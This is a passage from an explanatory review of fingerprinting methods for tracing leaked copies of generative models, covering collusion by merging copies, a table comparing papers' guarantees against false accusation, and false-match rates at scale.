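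In the tests, giving a second copy only 10 percent of the weight in a merge severely damaged the images. Adding more colluders did not improve them. On a scale where higher numbers mean a more faithful image, models merged from three copies scored 12.6 and models merged from 20 scored 11.0, compared with about 30 for other marking methods. Picking each model weight at random from one of two copies, or always keeping the larger one, gave scores of 5 to 6. Removing the module erased the marks but also ruined the images.

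These merges combined the copies as the distributor issued them, but colluders might first try to undo the disguise. According to the paper's equations, each filter in Ana's module is a reordered and rescaled version of one in Ben's, so colluders may be able to match the filters just by comparing them. Fei and colleagues analyse how difficult this alignment is, but colluders who manage it can average the copies without spoiling the images.

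The distributor would then have little evidence against them. Even when the disguise works, the distributor catches nobody, and the colluders keep their separate working copies. One advantage for innocent recipients is that a distributor that doesn't try to trace an unusable merged model cannot accuse the wrong person of making it.

### Proofs and clean test results

The methods differ in the kind of evidence they offer that innocents are safe.

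| Method | Evidence about false accusations | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues, ownership | Proved bound on claiming an unmarked model | Responses are random and secret |
| Nasery and colleagues, coalitions | Proved bound on naming an innocent | Collusion limit, unanimous answers, no lost pairs |
| Cohen and colleagues | Proved that the risk is negligible | Collusion limit, enough text, undetectable watermark |
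| Cheng and colleagues, licence checks | None; the formula covers only detection | Complete usage records |
| Xu and colleagues | Threshold set at a measured 5% error rate per text | New texts resemble the test texts |
| Fei and colleagues | No false matches in about a million comparisons | New images resemble the test images |

Fei and colleagues could replace their measurement with a proof. They assign the 48 marks at random, so the earlier figure of about 3 in 10 million applies to any string that is independent of an innocent recipient's marks, no matter how many colluders produced it.

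With 10,000 recipients, each unrelated image has about a 0.3 percent chance of matching somebody, which is still too high for large-scale searches. A distributor that checked 100,000 such images would get about 300 false matches on average. Fei and colleagues tested only 1,000 unmarked images against groups of up to 10,000 recipients.
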